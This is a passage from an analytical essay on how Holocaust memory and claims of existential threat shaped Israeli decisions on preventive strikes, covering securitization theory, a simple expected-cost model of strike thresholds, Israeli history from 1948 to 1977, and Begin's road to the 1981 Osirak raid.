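# Holocaust memory and claims of existential threat in Israeli decisions to strike nuclear programmes

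## What an existential claim does to a decision about preventive force

Israel has attacked the nuclear programmes of three countries. It bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, and it went to war with Iran in June 2025 and again in 2026. Prime Minister Menachem Begin justified the attack on Iraq as necessary to prevent a second Holocaust, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later said the same of the attacks on Iran. But such claims and attacks have not always coincided. Israel struck the Syrian reactor without public comment, and it did not attack Iran between 2009 and 2012, when its leaders' warnings about Iran were loudest.

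One can explain these decisions almost without mentioning the Holocaust. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy lists the strikes of 1981 and 2007 as examples of a general practice among states, attacking a rival before it crosses an important threshold of military power. In *Genocide and the Terror of History*, the historian Dirk Moses (2011) starts instead with the fear of annihilation and treats anticipatory violence as one of its products. Choosing between such accounts requires knowing how a claim of existential threat could affect a decision. It could change how leaders weigh a strike or what other people allow them to do, or it could change neither.

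### Prevention and pre-emption

A state uses pre-emptive force to answer an attack it believes to be imminent, and preventive force to stop a danger that may arise later. Levy describes the preventive motive as "better now than later", meaning that a state that expects its rival to grow stronger fights while it still has the advantage. On his account, states that pre-empt do not want a war but think they have no choice, whereas states that act preventively want one soon because they fear a worse one in the future.

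Politicians and journalists often use "pre-emption" for both pre-emptive and preventive attacks, which the scholar Scott Silverstone calls dangerous in the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*. The distinction matters because the evidence differs. A government that pre-empts can point to signs that an attack is on its way, while one that acts preventively has only a forecast, usually that the programme will produce a weapon, that the rival will still be hostile when it does, and that only force will stop the rival from using it. The American judge Richard Posner (2004), in *Preventive War Commentary*, defended preventive war in principle but conceded that the probability of the feared attack is always below one, since "the attacker might have changed his mind before attacking".

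Most rising powers are not bombed. Levy's examples include the Soviet Union and later China, both of which the United States let acquire nuclear weapons. He expects the preventive motive to be strongest when the shift in power looks large, fast and permanent, and when the declining state has no other way to protect itself, such as allies or more arms. For a limited strike on a single programme, he names narrower considerations: how likely the enemy is to retaliate and at what cost, whether the strike will really set the programme back, and how soon the enemy could rebuild. If the enemy could rebuild in a few years, the benefit may be too temporary to justify the risk. Levy does not mention survival in either the general conditions or the narrower considerations.

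### A claim needs an audience

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of how talk of survival enters politics. They call the process securitization and treat security as a type of politics that people can apply to many issues. Baele and Thomson lay out the sequence in *Securitization Theory*. A speaker tells an audience that some danger threatens the survival of a thing worth protecting and requires urgent measures outside the normal rules. The speaker is typically a political leader but can be a lobby or a bureaucracy, and the threatened thing may be a state, a people or a civilisation.

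Wæver borrowed the underlying idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences do things instead of describing them. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is getting married. In the same way, Wæver argued, a leader who calls something a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. The claim gets its force from the appeal to survival, because the leader is saying that unless we deal with this problem, nothing else will matter, since we will not be here or will not be free.

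The roles in securitization theory are easy to assign for Israel and Iran. Eric Thomson, in *The Copenhagen School and Securitizations, Macrosecuritizations, and the Formation of a Constellation*, casts Netanyahu as the speaker, the State of Israel and the security of the region as the threatened objects, Iran's nuclear programme and its theocratic government as the threats, and both Israelis and foreigners as the audience. He rightly declines to say whether the attempt succeeded, because a speech does not show that its audience accepted the claim. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, quote the 1998 book's rule that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, calls an attempt without that acceptance a "securitising move".

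In *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, published by the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) at Tel Aviv University, Ori Wertman and Christian Kaunert (2022) explain that acceptance has two parts. The audience has to both agree that the threat is existential and support the extraordinary measure. A minister may fully believe the warning of a second Holocaust and still vote against the air raid because he thinks that it will fail or that there is a better way.

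It also matters whose agreement the speaker needs. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, won the vote in Parliament without winning over the public. Scholars describe this as formal support without moral support, and formal support was enough for war. In the same year, as Wertman and Kaunert recount, the Senate ended the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness programme even though the defence secretary and the agency in charge backed it. When a strike is planned in secret, somebody still has to persuade the officials making the decision, so existential claims may be made in private even if there are no public speeches.

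The theory is weak on a point that a historian would want to rely on. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka complain that nobody has said clearly what counts as an audience accepting a claim. One proposal is to look for a change of policy, but that would be circular for a strike on a nuclear reactor. If the bombing is the proof that the audience accepted the claim, acceptance cannot also explain the bombing. A historian needs separate evidence of acceptance, such as a vote or the minutes of a debate.

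The theory also does not settle whether debate actually narrows. Baele and Thomson describe this as an assumption of Buzan and his colleagues, who thought that securitization inherently leaves less room for political contest. That may be true, but it needs to be checked in each case. McDonald adds that the framework focuses too much on the moment of the speech and neglects the years in which an audience learns to find a certain kind of threat believable. This criticism seems particularly apt for Israel, where the Holocaust was a living memory before any nuclear programme existed in the region.

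The theory also sets aside whether the claim is true. Wertman and Kaunert even say that nobody can completely verify whether a threat is "real". Setting truth aside is reasonable when studying persuasion but inadequate for judging an attack, because a leader who uses an existential claim to win over a cabinet may also be right.

### The strike threshold

So suppose that the claim is sincere and the decision-makers want only to minimise the expected damage. Let p be the chance that the programme, left alone, ends in catastrophe, and L the loss if it does. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of pL. A strike costs C, which has to cover everything from lost aircraft to retaliation and diplomatic isolation. It also cuts p by a fraction r, so that the chance of catastrophe afterwards is (1 − r)p. The expected cost of striking is (1 − r)pL + C, and this is less than pL exactly when

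prL > C.

If r is above 0, the strike pays once p is higher than C/(rL). This is the strike threshold. Setting C at 1, so that L counts how many times worse the catastrophe is than the strike, gives these values:

| Loss (L) | Threshold if a strike halves the risk (r = 0.5) | Threshold if it cuts the risk by a tenth (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 100% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 1% |

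A leader who persuades colleagues that the loss would be 1,000 rather than 10 lowers the probability needed to justify a strike from one in five to one in five hundred, without presenting any new facts about the programme. This is the most important effect an existential claim can have on a decision, and it is not irrational. If a few nuclear weapons could destroy a small country, its potential loss (L) is enormous, and its government should worry about probabilities that a larger country could ignore.

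A very large L can stop new evidence about p from changing the decision. If new intelligence cuts the estimate of p from 50% to 5%, the decision reverses when L is 10 and r is 0.5, because the threshold is 20%. If L is 1,000 and r is still 0.5, the threshold is 0.2%, so the decision stays the same. I doubt that any intelligence service can tell a chance of 0.2% from one of 1%.

 

Posner had reasoned in much this way. Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself again*, quotes his worked example. The enemy has a 50% chance of attacking once it has built up its forces, and the attack would cost the victim 100, so the expected cost is 50. Extra defences costing 15 would reduce that to 20, for a total of 35. A preventive strike would remove the danger at a cost of only 5, so it is justified. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the inputs, which include a strike that is certain to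 work and costs a third as much as the defences. *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004), a reply to Posner on the blog Crooked Timber, disputes those inputs. Many dangers that people once wanted to meet with a first strike went away peacefully, and many wars planned as quick victories became long ones that often ended in defeat. In the terms used here, advocates of prevention tend to set p too high and C too low.

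The effect of an L with no ceiling is easiest to see in a joke from the same exchange. *Invading the Moon* (Healy, 2004) relays a satirical "analysis" that puts the chance of an attack from the moon at five in a billion and the loss at the extinction of the human race. If a strike is sure to work, invading the moon is justified once L is more than 200 million times C. Anyone who holds that survival is worth any sacrifice has accepted a ratio at least that large. C then drops out of the comparison, and the decision depends only on which course of action leaves the smallest chance of catastrophe.

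A strike can increase the probability of catastrophe, p, by convincing the enemy that it needs a bomb or by driving a half-open programme underground, in which case r is negative. Suppose p is 20% and a strike raises it by a fifth, to 24%. If the loss from the catastrophe, L, is 10, the strike leaves the attacker worse off by 1.4, with 1 from the strike itself and 0.4 from the added expected loss. If L is 1,000, the attacker is worse off by 41. When a strike raises the risk, a larger potential loss therefore strengthens the case against attacking. A claim that the nation's survival is at stake makes it more important to know whether a strike will work, but is not evidence that it will.

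Diplomacy and deterrence can be compared with a strike in the same way. Suppose that negotiations cost 0.2 and cut the risk by 30%, while a strike costs 1 and cuts it by 50%. With L at 10, negotiating beats doing nothing once p is above about 7%, but striking beats negotiating only when p is above 40%, twice the threshold for striking rather than doing nothing. Raising L to 1,000 lowers the 40% threshold to 0.4%, because the strike cuts the risk by more. If negotiations cut the risk by as much as the strike and cost less, no value of L can make the strike the better choice. A leader who cites a terrible danger to justify an air raid therefore also needs to claim that this enemy will neither keep a bargain nor fear retaliation.

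### The point of no return

The calculations so far compare only attacking with not attacking. Governments can also wait, which has value because they may learn something. With C still at 1, r at 0.5 and L at 10, and with p at 30%, attacking today is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 0.5. If the government can safely wait a year and will learn in that time whether the programme is heading for catastrophe, it can strike only in the 30% of cases where it is, when a strike is worth 4, and avoid a needless attack in the rest. Waiting is therefore worth 0.3 × 4, or 1.2, more than twice as much as striking now.

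A claimed point of no return, after which force can no longer stop the programme, removes the advantage of waiting. If a strike next year will achieve nothing, striking today, at 0.5, is the better choice. A less absolute claim can also favour attacking now. In this example, it does so if delay will cut the strike's effectiveness from 0.5 to below about 0.27.

With L at 1,000, the margin nearly disappears: striking now is worth 149 and waiting 149.7, so a fall in effectiveness from 0.5 to just under 0.498 is enough to favour striking now. Existential claims and claims about closing windows thus strengthen each other. Once people accept that the loss would be total, a slight worry that the chance to act is slipping away will favour a strike just as a proven deadline would. Levy similarly argues that a rapid shift in power makes a military response more likely because it leaves less time to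 find allies or seek an accommodation. But a deadline is at least a claim about centrifuges, tunnels and aircraft, which others can check when the date passes.

Elected leaders face the consequences of a war they start now but can leave the consequences of inaction to their successors, which should make them reluctant to gamble. Levy counters with evidence from psychology that people take more risks when they believe they are losing. He quotes Bismarck, who said preventive war was "like suicide for fear of death".

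### Reasoning from Hitler

Nobody can observe p, r or L directly. Decision-makers rely on their own perception of the enemy, which is why Wertman and Kaunert, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, think it difficult to explain international politics without studying perception. A historical analogy is a quick way to form that perception. A leader who decides that today's enemy is another Hitler no longer has to estimate each quantity separately. The leader can infer that p is high because Hitler meant what he said, and that L is as large as it can be because he murdered a people. Diplomacy seems useless because Hitler broke his agreements, and it seems already late because those who waited to confront him suffered more. The leader can also dismiss anyone who objects as an appeaser.

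Each of these inferences could be right, and sometimes a threat to destroy a country is meant literally. The reasoning is weak when it accepts them all together, because a government may resemble Nazi Germany in its hatred but differ from it in military strength or fear of retaliation, and each difference affects a different part of the calculation. Selection bias is also a problem, since people remember the dictator who started a world war better than the feared rivals who did not.

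Even the original case is less clear than the analogy needs it to be. Posner suggested that a war to overthrow Hitler would have been the right response to the German reoccupation of the Rhineland in 1936. *Consequentialism for beginners* doubts this even with hindsight, and denies that what people knew about Hitler at the time could have justified it. Levy reports Silverstone's finding that British leaders rejected force in 1936 partly because they feared it would not solve their security problem and would leave an unstable and illegitimate order behind. They may have been wrong, but they were considering r.

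Jewish tradition has an older analogy of the same kind in Amalek, the biblical people that attacked the weakest of the Israelites. The name has been applied to later persecutors, from Haman in the Book of Esther to Hitler. Moses cites the American journalist Jeffrey Goldberg, who wrote in 2009, after talking to an adviser to Netanyahu, that if Iran's programme is "Amalek's arsenal" a prime minister must seek its destruction whatever his allies think. This reasoning infers what Israel must do from what the enemy is, and leaves out whether an attack would succeed.

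### When the fear of genocide licenses violence

Moses borrows the phrase "terror of history" from the scholar of religion Mircea Eliade to describe how a group responds to a past it finds unbearable. He argues that families and public rituals pass the fear of annihilation on to people who never lived through the events. Those people then see present conflicts as the old catastrophe returning, and strike first in what they sincerely regard as self-defence. The other side sees the attack as unprovoked, which confirms its own fears, and the violence escalates. Moses finds this pattern among Palestinians and Islamists as well as Israelis.

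Moses argues that if the aim is to prevent another genocide, "no limits can be set on action", which matches the case of unlimited L. He also argues that because anticipated threats cannot be falsified, people who warn against escalation can be accused of appeasement and treachery. A strike may make the claim of a threat even harder to test, because if no catastrophe follows, supporters of the strike can credit it and critics can say there was never any danger.

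The obvious objection is that the danger may be real. Moses reproduces this objection from an interview in which the journalist Ari Shavit confronted Avraham Burg, a former speaker of the Israeli parliament who had called Israel a society traumatised by the Holocaust. Shavit said that Israelis do not live in Iceland, and that Iran's president was not Hitler but was not a mirage either, and was promising to eradicate their country. Moses accepts that some vigilance is healthy and criticises only "hyper-vigilance", which confuses danger with imminent existential threat. But he gives no test that people who feel threatened could use to tell the two apart, and explaining where their fear came from does not show that it is mistaken.

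His evidence also consists mostly of psychological research and statements by politicians and intellectuals. It makes the mechanism plausible but does not show that it influenced any particular cabinet. He overstates the point about falsification. Nobody can refute a prediction that an enemy will attack some day, but a prediction that it will have a bomb by a given year can be shown to be wrong, and one can then see how the person who made it responds.

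### What would count as evidence

The first of three distinct hypotheses is that the leader acts from conviction. He believes that the nation's survival is at stake and orders a strike that he would not otherwise have ordered. If so, we would expect him to say much the same in private as in public, and to accept weaker evidence or greater losses than colleagues who do not share the belief.

A leader may also use the existential claim to win support for a decision made on other grounds, perhaps the balance of power or an election. In that case, the leader would probably give different reasons in private, and the language would vary more with the audience than with the state of the enemy's programme. The aim need not be a strike. Thomson describes Netanyahu as pressing for heavier sanctions backed by a threat of force, and a prime minister might talk of annihilation mainly to frighten other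 governments into acting for him.

The remaining possibility is that the claim has no separate effect, and states strike when they are able to and can bear the consequences, whatever their leaders say. This hypothesis deserves more credit than it usually gets, because on its face the record fits it. Israel has attacked both with and without the rhetoric, and has also held back while the rhetoric was loud. But a claim can matter without deciding the outcome. It may have persuaded the prime minister but not the ministers and generals whose agreement he needed, and leaders who are silent in public may talk a good deal about survival in private. A leader who uses the claim to win support may also believe it, since people often argue hardest for what they believe.

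Four signs help to separate the hypotheses in a given case. The most direct is dissent among the decision-makers. If ministers, generals and intelligence chiefs argued freely and some voted no, the existential claim did not end debate, at least over formal support. Unanimity is less informative, because people also agree when the evidence is good. Interpreting it requires knowing whether anyone changed sides and which argument persuaded them.

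Public and private dissent can diverge, as they did for Blair. Assessing public dissent means checking whether opposition politicians, retired officials and newspapers objected before the attack or only afterwards, and whether their opponents answered them or called them appeasers. Laboratory experiments can show whether reminders of the Holocaust make individuals more willing to support force, but not whether a real opposition fell silent because of such reminders. There is no public debate before a secret strike, so no conclusion can be drawn from its absence.

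The threshold bears most directly on how much evidence deciders demand. A larger loss (L) justifies acting on a lower probability (p), so a government that attacks on uncertain intelligence has not necessarily been careless. It still needs good grounds for thinking that a strike will reduce the danger, and will reduce it more than diplomacy or deterrence would. If deciders examined those points rigorously, the existential claim lowered only the standard of proof for the threat itself. If they took the size of the danger as evidence that bombing would help, the claim also weakened standards it should not have affected.

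Finally, a leader who reasons from evidence should revise the estimate of the threat, up or down, when inspectors gain access, a deadline passes without a bomb, or a strike destroys much of the programme, and should explain why. If the leader still calls the threat existential after every such change, and revises only the date or the weapon in question, the claim was not based on the evidence offered for it.

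## Holocaust memory and Israeli security before Begin, 1948–1977

In Israel's early years, Holocaust survivors made up about a third of the country's Jews, yet the genocide had little place in public life. Schoolbooks barely covered it before the 1960s, and the country did not officially observe a remembrance day until 1959. Lustick (2017), in *The Holocaust in Israeli Political Culture*, attributes the silence partly to survivors, many of whom did not want to relive their suffering, and partly to other Israelis, who despised the victims for supposedly going to their deaths without a fight.

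When politicians did discuss the Holocaust, they disagreed about what it required of them. In the early 1950s the first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, sought reparations from West Germany. The new state badly needed the money, and he argued that the murderers should not also inherit from their victims. Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called the agreement a deal with the devil, and a mob he had organised marched on parliament.

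### Ben-Gurion and the reactor at Dimona

Ben-Gurion disliked public mourning and spoke at only one Holocaust memorial event, in 1963, shortly before he retired. In private he was afraid, and he once told an aide that he had lain awake all night with "one fear in my heart: a combined attack by all Arab armies". The historian Avner Cohen, who quotes the remark in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998), argues that a determination never to be helpless again drove Ben-Gurion's campaign for a Jewish state and later his pursuit of nuclear weapons.

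In his 2008 chapter *Israel*, Cohen reconstructs the reasoning. The Arab states would not soon accept the outcome of the 1948 war, so Israel had to expect more wars. It had no formal ally and might lose a conventional arms race against a coalition with far more people and land. Science was the one field where it could make up the difference. For Ben-Gurion, the lesson of the Holocaust was that a small nation in this position needs its own insurance against the worst case. In *The Holocaust and Israel's Domestic, Foreign and Security Policy*, Aronson (2009) adds that Ben-Gurion thought the Arabs could recover from any defeat and try again, whereas a single defeat might bring Israel a new Holocaust.

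Ben-Gurion therefore believed as firmly as any later prime minister that Israel could lose everything. But he concluded that it should deter its enemies by being able to hurt them so badly that none would risk trying to destroy it. According to Aronson, an Israeli bomb was also meant to give Arab leaders an excuse to abandon their promise to eliminate Israel, which they could hardly do as long as they had overwhelming superiority in conventional arms.

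Deterrence works only on an enemy that fears retaliation, so it is hard to rely on deterrence while believing that the enemy is another Hitler. Yigal Allon and Israel Galili, ministers from a left-wing nationalist party, wanted Israel to rely on conventional weapons, and their party favoured striking first. Aronson says that the party distrusted the nuclear programme partly because it considered Arab behaviour irrational. A group of intellectuals, including the philosopher Martin Buber, opposed any Israeli bomb. They argued that it would prompt other countries in the region to build their own, and that a small country would be the most vulnerable in a nuclear war.

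Cohen also traces the intellectuals' argument to the Holocaust, since Israel did not want to be responsible for another Auschwitz. He thinks it still shapes policy, because Israel has never acknowledged its nuclear weapons and tries to stop its enemies from acquiring any. The fear that led Israel to build Dimona thus also gave it a reason to attack other countries' reactors.

Ben-Gurion's exact intentions remain uncertain. Israel still keeps much of the record secret, and Cohen calls parts of his own account tentative and at times speculative. Ben-Gurion apparently told close colleagues that he was building an option for future leaders, not that he had decided to make a bomb.

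### Was 1956 a "never again" war?

In October 1956 Israel invaded Egypt's Sinai peninsula under a secret plan with Britain and France. President Gamal Abdel Nasser had blockaded the Suez Canal and the Straits of Tiran, the sea route to Israel's southern port, and the Soviet Union was arming Egypt. Aronson complains that scholars still treat the invasion as a classic preventive war by a country that had learned from the Holocaust to act alone.

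Aronson concedes that Israelis often said their neighbours had inherited the Nazi attitude to Jews, but maintains that Ben-Gurion's government avoided equating Egypt with Nazi Germany "in operative terms". The government saw no justification for starting a preventive war, even after the blockades, and concentrated on absorbing immigrants. It went to war only once France had become an unofficial ally and had begun negotiating with Israel over a nuclear reactor.

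Cohen's account of the reactor fits this timing. Shimon Peres, then director general of the Defence Ministry, favoured joining the French partly because he saw a chance to obtain a reactor. By his own account, he finalised the agreement with two French leaders during a break in the secret conference that planned the war, just before the signing.

Ben-Gurion repeatedly called Nasser a new Hitler, as Lustick notes. This does not refute Aronson, whose argument is about decisions rather than speeches, but Aronson cites no cabinet record to show how ministers reasoned. The sequence of events is better evidence. A government that believed Nasser was another Hitler would have had reason to attack when he closed the straits, with or without allies. Waiting for two powerful partners suggests that Ben-Gurion was weighing the war's likely losses against its chances of success. But if the reactor was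 his answer to the Holocaust, the memory did influence the war, because Israel hoped to gain the reactor by joining it.

### The Eichmann trial

In Argentina, Israeli agents kidnapped Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the extermination camps. His trial opened in Jerusalem in April 1961. Ben-Gurion wanted the trial to teach young Israelis, who took their state for granted, why Jews needed one. He also wanted to protect relations with West Germany, a source of money and arms, so he edited the indictment to blame "Nazi Germany" rather than Germany.

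Israeli radio broadcast the Eichmann trial live for four months. One survivor, the writer Yehiel Dinur, described Auschwitz as another planet and then collapsed on the stand. Listeners who had assumed they would have fought back began to think that they too would have succumbed in such a place. Lustick sees this as a turning point. In the 1950s Israelis had identified with the few Jews who took up arms in the ghettos, but after the trial they identified with the millions who had no chance to fight.

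In her doctoral thesis, *Trauma and the Making of Israel's Security*, Starman argues that the trial greatly helped the survivors but traumatised the rest of Israel's Jews, who came to identify with them.

The trial also hurt Ben-Gurion. He had assured Israelis that West Germany was a "different Germany", and after months of testimony many of them doubted it. His opponents on the left and right took advantage.

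### The German scientists in Egypt

In July 1962 Nasser announced that Egypt had tested missiles that could reach any point in Israel. The news surprised the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. According to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Israeli officials had dismissed earlier reports of the project as bravado. After the announcement, the project became a top priority.

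The missile builders were Germans. The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic* reports that about 35 specialists were recruited, and describes the Mossad's director, Isser Harel, bringing Ben-Gurion a document copied from Egyptian intelligence mail that August. Some of the recruits had developed the V-1 and V-2 rockets that Germany fired at Britain. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*, Otto Joklik, an Austrian scientist on the project, claimed that the new rockets would carry radioactive waste.

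Ben-Gurion ordered the Mossad to stop the programme. The Publishers Weekly review of *Operation Damocles*, the historian Roger Howard's book on the campaign, lists letter bombs, break-ins at fuel laboratories, assassinations and appeals to officials in Bonn. The Mossad's own case study emphasises Egypt's total dependence on foreign specialists. The planners therefore had reason not only to fear the programme but also to think that using force to frighten the specialists away could cripple it.

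Ben-Gurion took the missiles seriously but rejected Harel's view of what they revealed about Germany. Harel campaigned against West Germany in the press with arguments drawn from the Holocaust. Begin accused West Germany of using Egypt to evade a ban on making unconventional weapons, and accused Ben-Gurion of collaborating with the enemy. Some politicians called the West German government the successor of the Third Reich. Ben-Gurion replied that West Germany was a promising democracy, and accepted its argument that it could not stop private citizens from working abroad. He also knew that West Germany was secretly giving Israel military aid.

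Israel Hayom's *Declassified 1960s documents point to Israeli-German crisis* reports that the intimidation campaign came to light in March 1963 and that Harel resigned after clashing with Ben-Gurion. Israeli Military Intelligence soon established that the missiles had neither unconventional warheads nor guidance systems. That finding could not satisfy people who objected to Germans building any weapon for use against Jews. Ben-Gurion had judged the danger better than Harel, but he too resigned in June, weakened by the affair and under heavy pressure from President John F. Kennedy over Dimona.

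Aronson argues that Nasser's missiles were useless as practical weapons, but that Nasser used the danger they seemed to pose to persuade the United States to press Israel to give up its nuclear programme. Israelis had strengthened his case by exaggerating the threat from the missiles.

### The weeks before the June 1967 war

In May 1967 Nasser moved his army into Sinai, ordered out the United Nations force that separated it from Israel, and closed the Straits of Tiran again. Arab governments spoke openly of destroying Israel. During the three weeks of waiting that followed, many Israeli Jews imagined they were about to become victims of an extermination campaign, and people said the world was prepared to abandon the Jews again. A halting radio address by Levi Eshkol, who had succeeded Ben-Gurion as prime minister, made the mood worse.

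Officials saw the military balance differently. In the magazine MERIP, the historian Shira Robinson writes that Israeli and American intelligence "easily predicted" the Israeli victory, and Lustick reports that many historians now think the country was never in as much danger as people believed. Expecting victory is very far from expecting genocide, but it does not make fear unreasonable, since the forecast may depend on Israel attacking first, and a state can win a war and still suffer terrible losses.

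Officials feared something more specific. On 17 May two Egyptian aircraft flew over the Dimona reactor. That evening General Aharon Yariv, the head of Military Intelligence, dropped his earlier view that Egypt's intentions were benign. Four days later Eshkol told ministers he expected Egypt to block the straits, bomb the reactor and then launch a full assault. Cohen believes anxiety about Dimona helped end the cabinet's deadlock in early June. He also cites credible reports that Israel had by then improvised two nuclear devices. The public, which felt helpless, did not know about them, and the government kept its pledge not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the region.

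The cabinet deliberated for a long time because attacking had its own risks, which Aronson lists as an Egyptian raid on Dimona, the loss of the port of Eilat and guerrilla attacks from Gaza. Ministers hoped Washington would get the blockade lifted and spare them the choice. Eshkol looked weak while he waited, and public pressure forced him to hand the defence ministry to Moshe Dayan, a former chief of staff, and to bring Begin into the government. Lustick says Dayan's appointment made war inevitable.

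In 1967 a frightened public pushed a hesitant leader, the reverse of securitization theory, in which a leader alarms an audience. The public's fear probably affected the decision to attack by changing who made it, though Dayan also had an ordinary military reason to attack, since Israel expected to win and could not keep its reserves mobilised indefinitely. Israel destroyed Egypt's air force in a surprise raid and won the war within days. Robinson, summarising the work of the Israeli historian Idith Zertal, notes that after the victory Israelis became more convinced that they had barely escaped a second genocide.

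### Lustick, Zertal and the question of manufacture

Lustick distinguishes four ways in which Israelis have understood the Holocaust, all present since the 1940s. Ben-Gurion's generation treated it as a "Zionist proof-text", evidence that Jews without a state were doomed. Leaders also regarded it as a "wasting asset", a source of foreign sympathy that they had to use before it ran out, as they did in seeking reparations. Others saw it as an "object lesson" in human rights, which some Israelis have invoked to criticise their army's treatment of Palestinians. The fourth view treats it as a "template for Jewish life", in which non-Jews will always be liable to turn on Jews and every serious enemy resembles the Nazis.

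These readings of the Holocaust affect the case for preventive force differently. Treating it as a proof-text supports having a strong army but gives no guidance on when to use it, and seeking foreign sympathy can be a reason for restraint. Treating it as a template makes an attack much easier to justify, because those who do so have already decided what the enemy intends.

Lustick argues that the template had prevailed by the 1980s, after the Eichmann trial and the wars of 1967 and 1973 had prepared the way. The surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973 killed more than three times as many Israelis as the 1967 war. Lustick writes that Dayan panicked early in the fighting and recommended using nuclear weapons. No triumph followed to dispel the fear, and Begin, who had invoked the Holocaust more consistently than any other major politician, won power in 1977. Lustick's evidence comes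 mostly from speeches, schoolbooks, ceremonies and surveys, which are good evidence of what politicians could expect an audience to feel but much weaker evidence of how a cabinet would vote.

Zertal's *Israel's Holocaust and the Politics of Nationhood* (2005) is more accusatory. She describes leaders who chose what the nation would remember, partly by silencing surviving Warsaw ghetto fighters who objected when the state claimed their uprising as a Zionist act. She says that the "Nazification of the enemy" began before 1948 and reached a new intensity in the weeks before the 1967 war. In her view, it combined a belief in absolute victimhood with the pursuit of absolute power and left Israel closed to rational argument with its neighbours.

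Aronson accuses Zertal and like-minded scholars of helping those who deny Israel's legitimacy, but this criticises the effects of their work without answering their arguments. A better objection is that the fear was real, since hundreds of thousands of Israelis had survived an attempt to exterminate them and did not need to be taught that it could happen. Lustick himself quotes the journalist Amos Elon, who wrote in 1971 that the memory "makes Arab threats of annihilation sound plausible". Starman argues that the trauma distorted how Israel perceived threats, and that a few traumatised leaders could greatly affect policy in a young state with a small elite and a powerful prime minister.

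The objection rebuts any claim that politicians invented the fear, but it does not explain why the public expression of that fear changed so much. If trauma alone accounted for it, it should have been strongest in the 1950s, when memories were freshest. But survivors were mostly quiet then, and Aronson observes that few of them took an active part in the fight over reparations, which politicians conducted in their name. Politicians appealed to a real fear, which some of them, including Begin, shared, but they decided when to do so and against whom.

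## Begin and the Osirak strike, 1981

Menachem Begin came from Brest-Litovsk, then a Polish town, where the Germans murdered his father, mother and brother. He fled Warsaw in September 1939. The Soviet police arrested him in Vilna a year later and sent him to a labour camp, and he reached Palestine in 1942 as a soldier in a Polish army. In 1952 he led the campaign against accepting reparations from Germany, which was a popular cause for an opposition politician and also a personal one, because the Germans had killed his parents. Parliament suspended him for several months over the campaign's march on its building.

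That loss alone does not easily explain the bombing of 1981, because Begin was arguing for attack before the genocide began. Peleg-Uziyahu (2016), in *מלחמת בררה מוסרית* ("A Moral War of Choice"), traces this position to the late 1930s. In 1938, at the Warsaw congress of Betar, the youth movement of the Zionist right, Begin said that the world's conscience no longer responded to moral pressure and that Zionism had to become military. Betar members swore never to raise an arm except in defence. Begin proposed that they also swear to conquer their homeland, and the congress agreed.

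Begin also drew a rule about timing from the Holocaust. The Warsaw ghetto fighters rose when the Germans had already surrounded them, and he treated their revolt as an example to avoid. He preferred the Maccabees, Jewish rebels of the second century BC, who rose in time to win. In 1946 he wrote that a people must fight before the enemy surrounds it. In the 1950s he turned this into a policy that Israel should attack at a moment that suited it, with allies and on one front at a time, though a strategist with no interest in the Holocaust could have set the same conditions. In February 1955 he told a closed meeting of his party that Israel should hit the Arabs while they were still weak.

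Begin used the word "Holocaust" more carefully than his speeches suggest. In the mid-1950s he explained that he meant a surprise attack on several fronts that killed tens of thousands. He said this would be a terrible blow to a people that had just lost millions, but would not end the state. According to Peleg-Uziyahu, Begin saw a real danger of annihilation only if Israel's enemies obtained weapons of mass destruction.

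By that standard, the German scientists in Egypt posed the first such danger. Begin first responded, in 1962, that Israel must have a similar weapon. By June 1963 he no longer trusted deterrence. He asked parliament whether there could be a telephone line between Jerusalem and Cairo like the one between Moscow and Washington, and said that Arab leaders would give in to the temptation to destroy Israel even if it could retaliate. He concluded that Israel had to believe an enemy who announced that he would destroy it, and stop him from getting the means. In March 1964 he spoke of the million and a half Jewish children murdered by the Nazis and of the living Israeli child who might share their fate. Sixteen years later, on his way to the cabinet meeting that decided to bomb Iraq's reactor, he used the same images with his aides, telling them about children he had seen in a Jerusalem playground.

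Begin had said this for decades, in closed meetings as well as open ones, which is good evidence that he meant it but weaker evidence that Holocaust memory caused the raid. He had favoured striking first since before the Holocaust, and a rule that an enemy must be stopped does not help decide whether bombing would work.

### Osirak before the vote

In 1976 France sold Iraq a 40-megawatt research reactor, which the French named Osirak, and promised to supply 72 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93 per cent. Iraq could have obtained material for a weapon by seizing the fuel or by irradiating natural uranium in the reactor and extracting the plutonium. But Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspectors. The contract reportedly limited the fuel in the country to 24 kilograms at any time, and from 1979 France insisted that its own staff supervise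 the site for ten years.

Israelis had reasons unrelated to the Holocaust to be suspicious of Iraq's nuclear programme. Ford's thesis, *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2004), draws on interviews in Israel and on the journalist Shlomo Nakdimon's history of the affair. Ford points out that Iraq had barely used the Soviet research reactor it already owned, and had first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein called the French agreement the first actual step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Iraq had also refused to sign an armistice with Israel in 1949, when Israel's neighbours did. Ford also cites Saddam's use of poison gas against Iranians and his own people, but the well-documented gas attacks came after 1981 and cannot have influenced Begin.

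Yitzhak Rabin's Labour government reportedly began planning a strike before Begin took office in 1977. By spring 1979, according to the strategist Karl Mueller, Begin had concluded that Israel would have to attack. Israel tried other methods first. Saboteurs, probably from the Mossad, blew up the reactor's core in a French port in April 1979, and in June 1980 an unknown assailant murdered an Egyptian scientist working on the project. A month later the cabinet called for a press campaign to alarm foreign opinion, especially in France.

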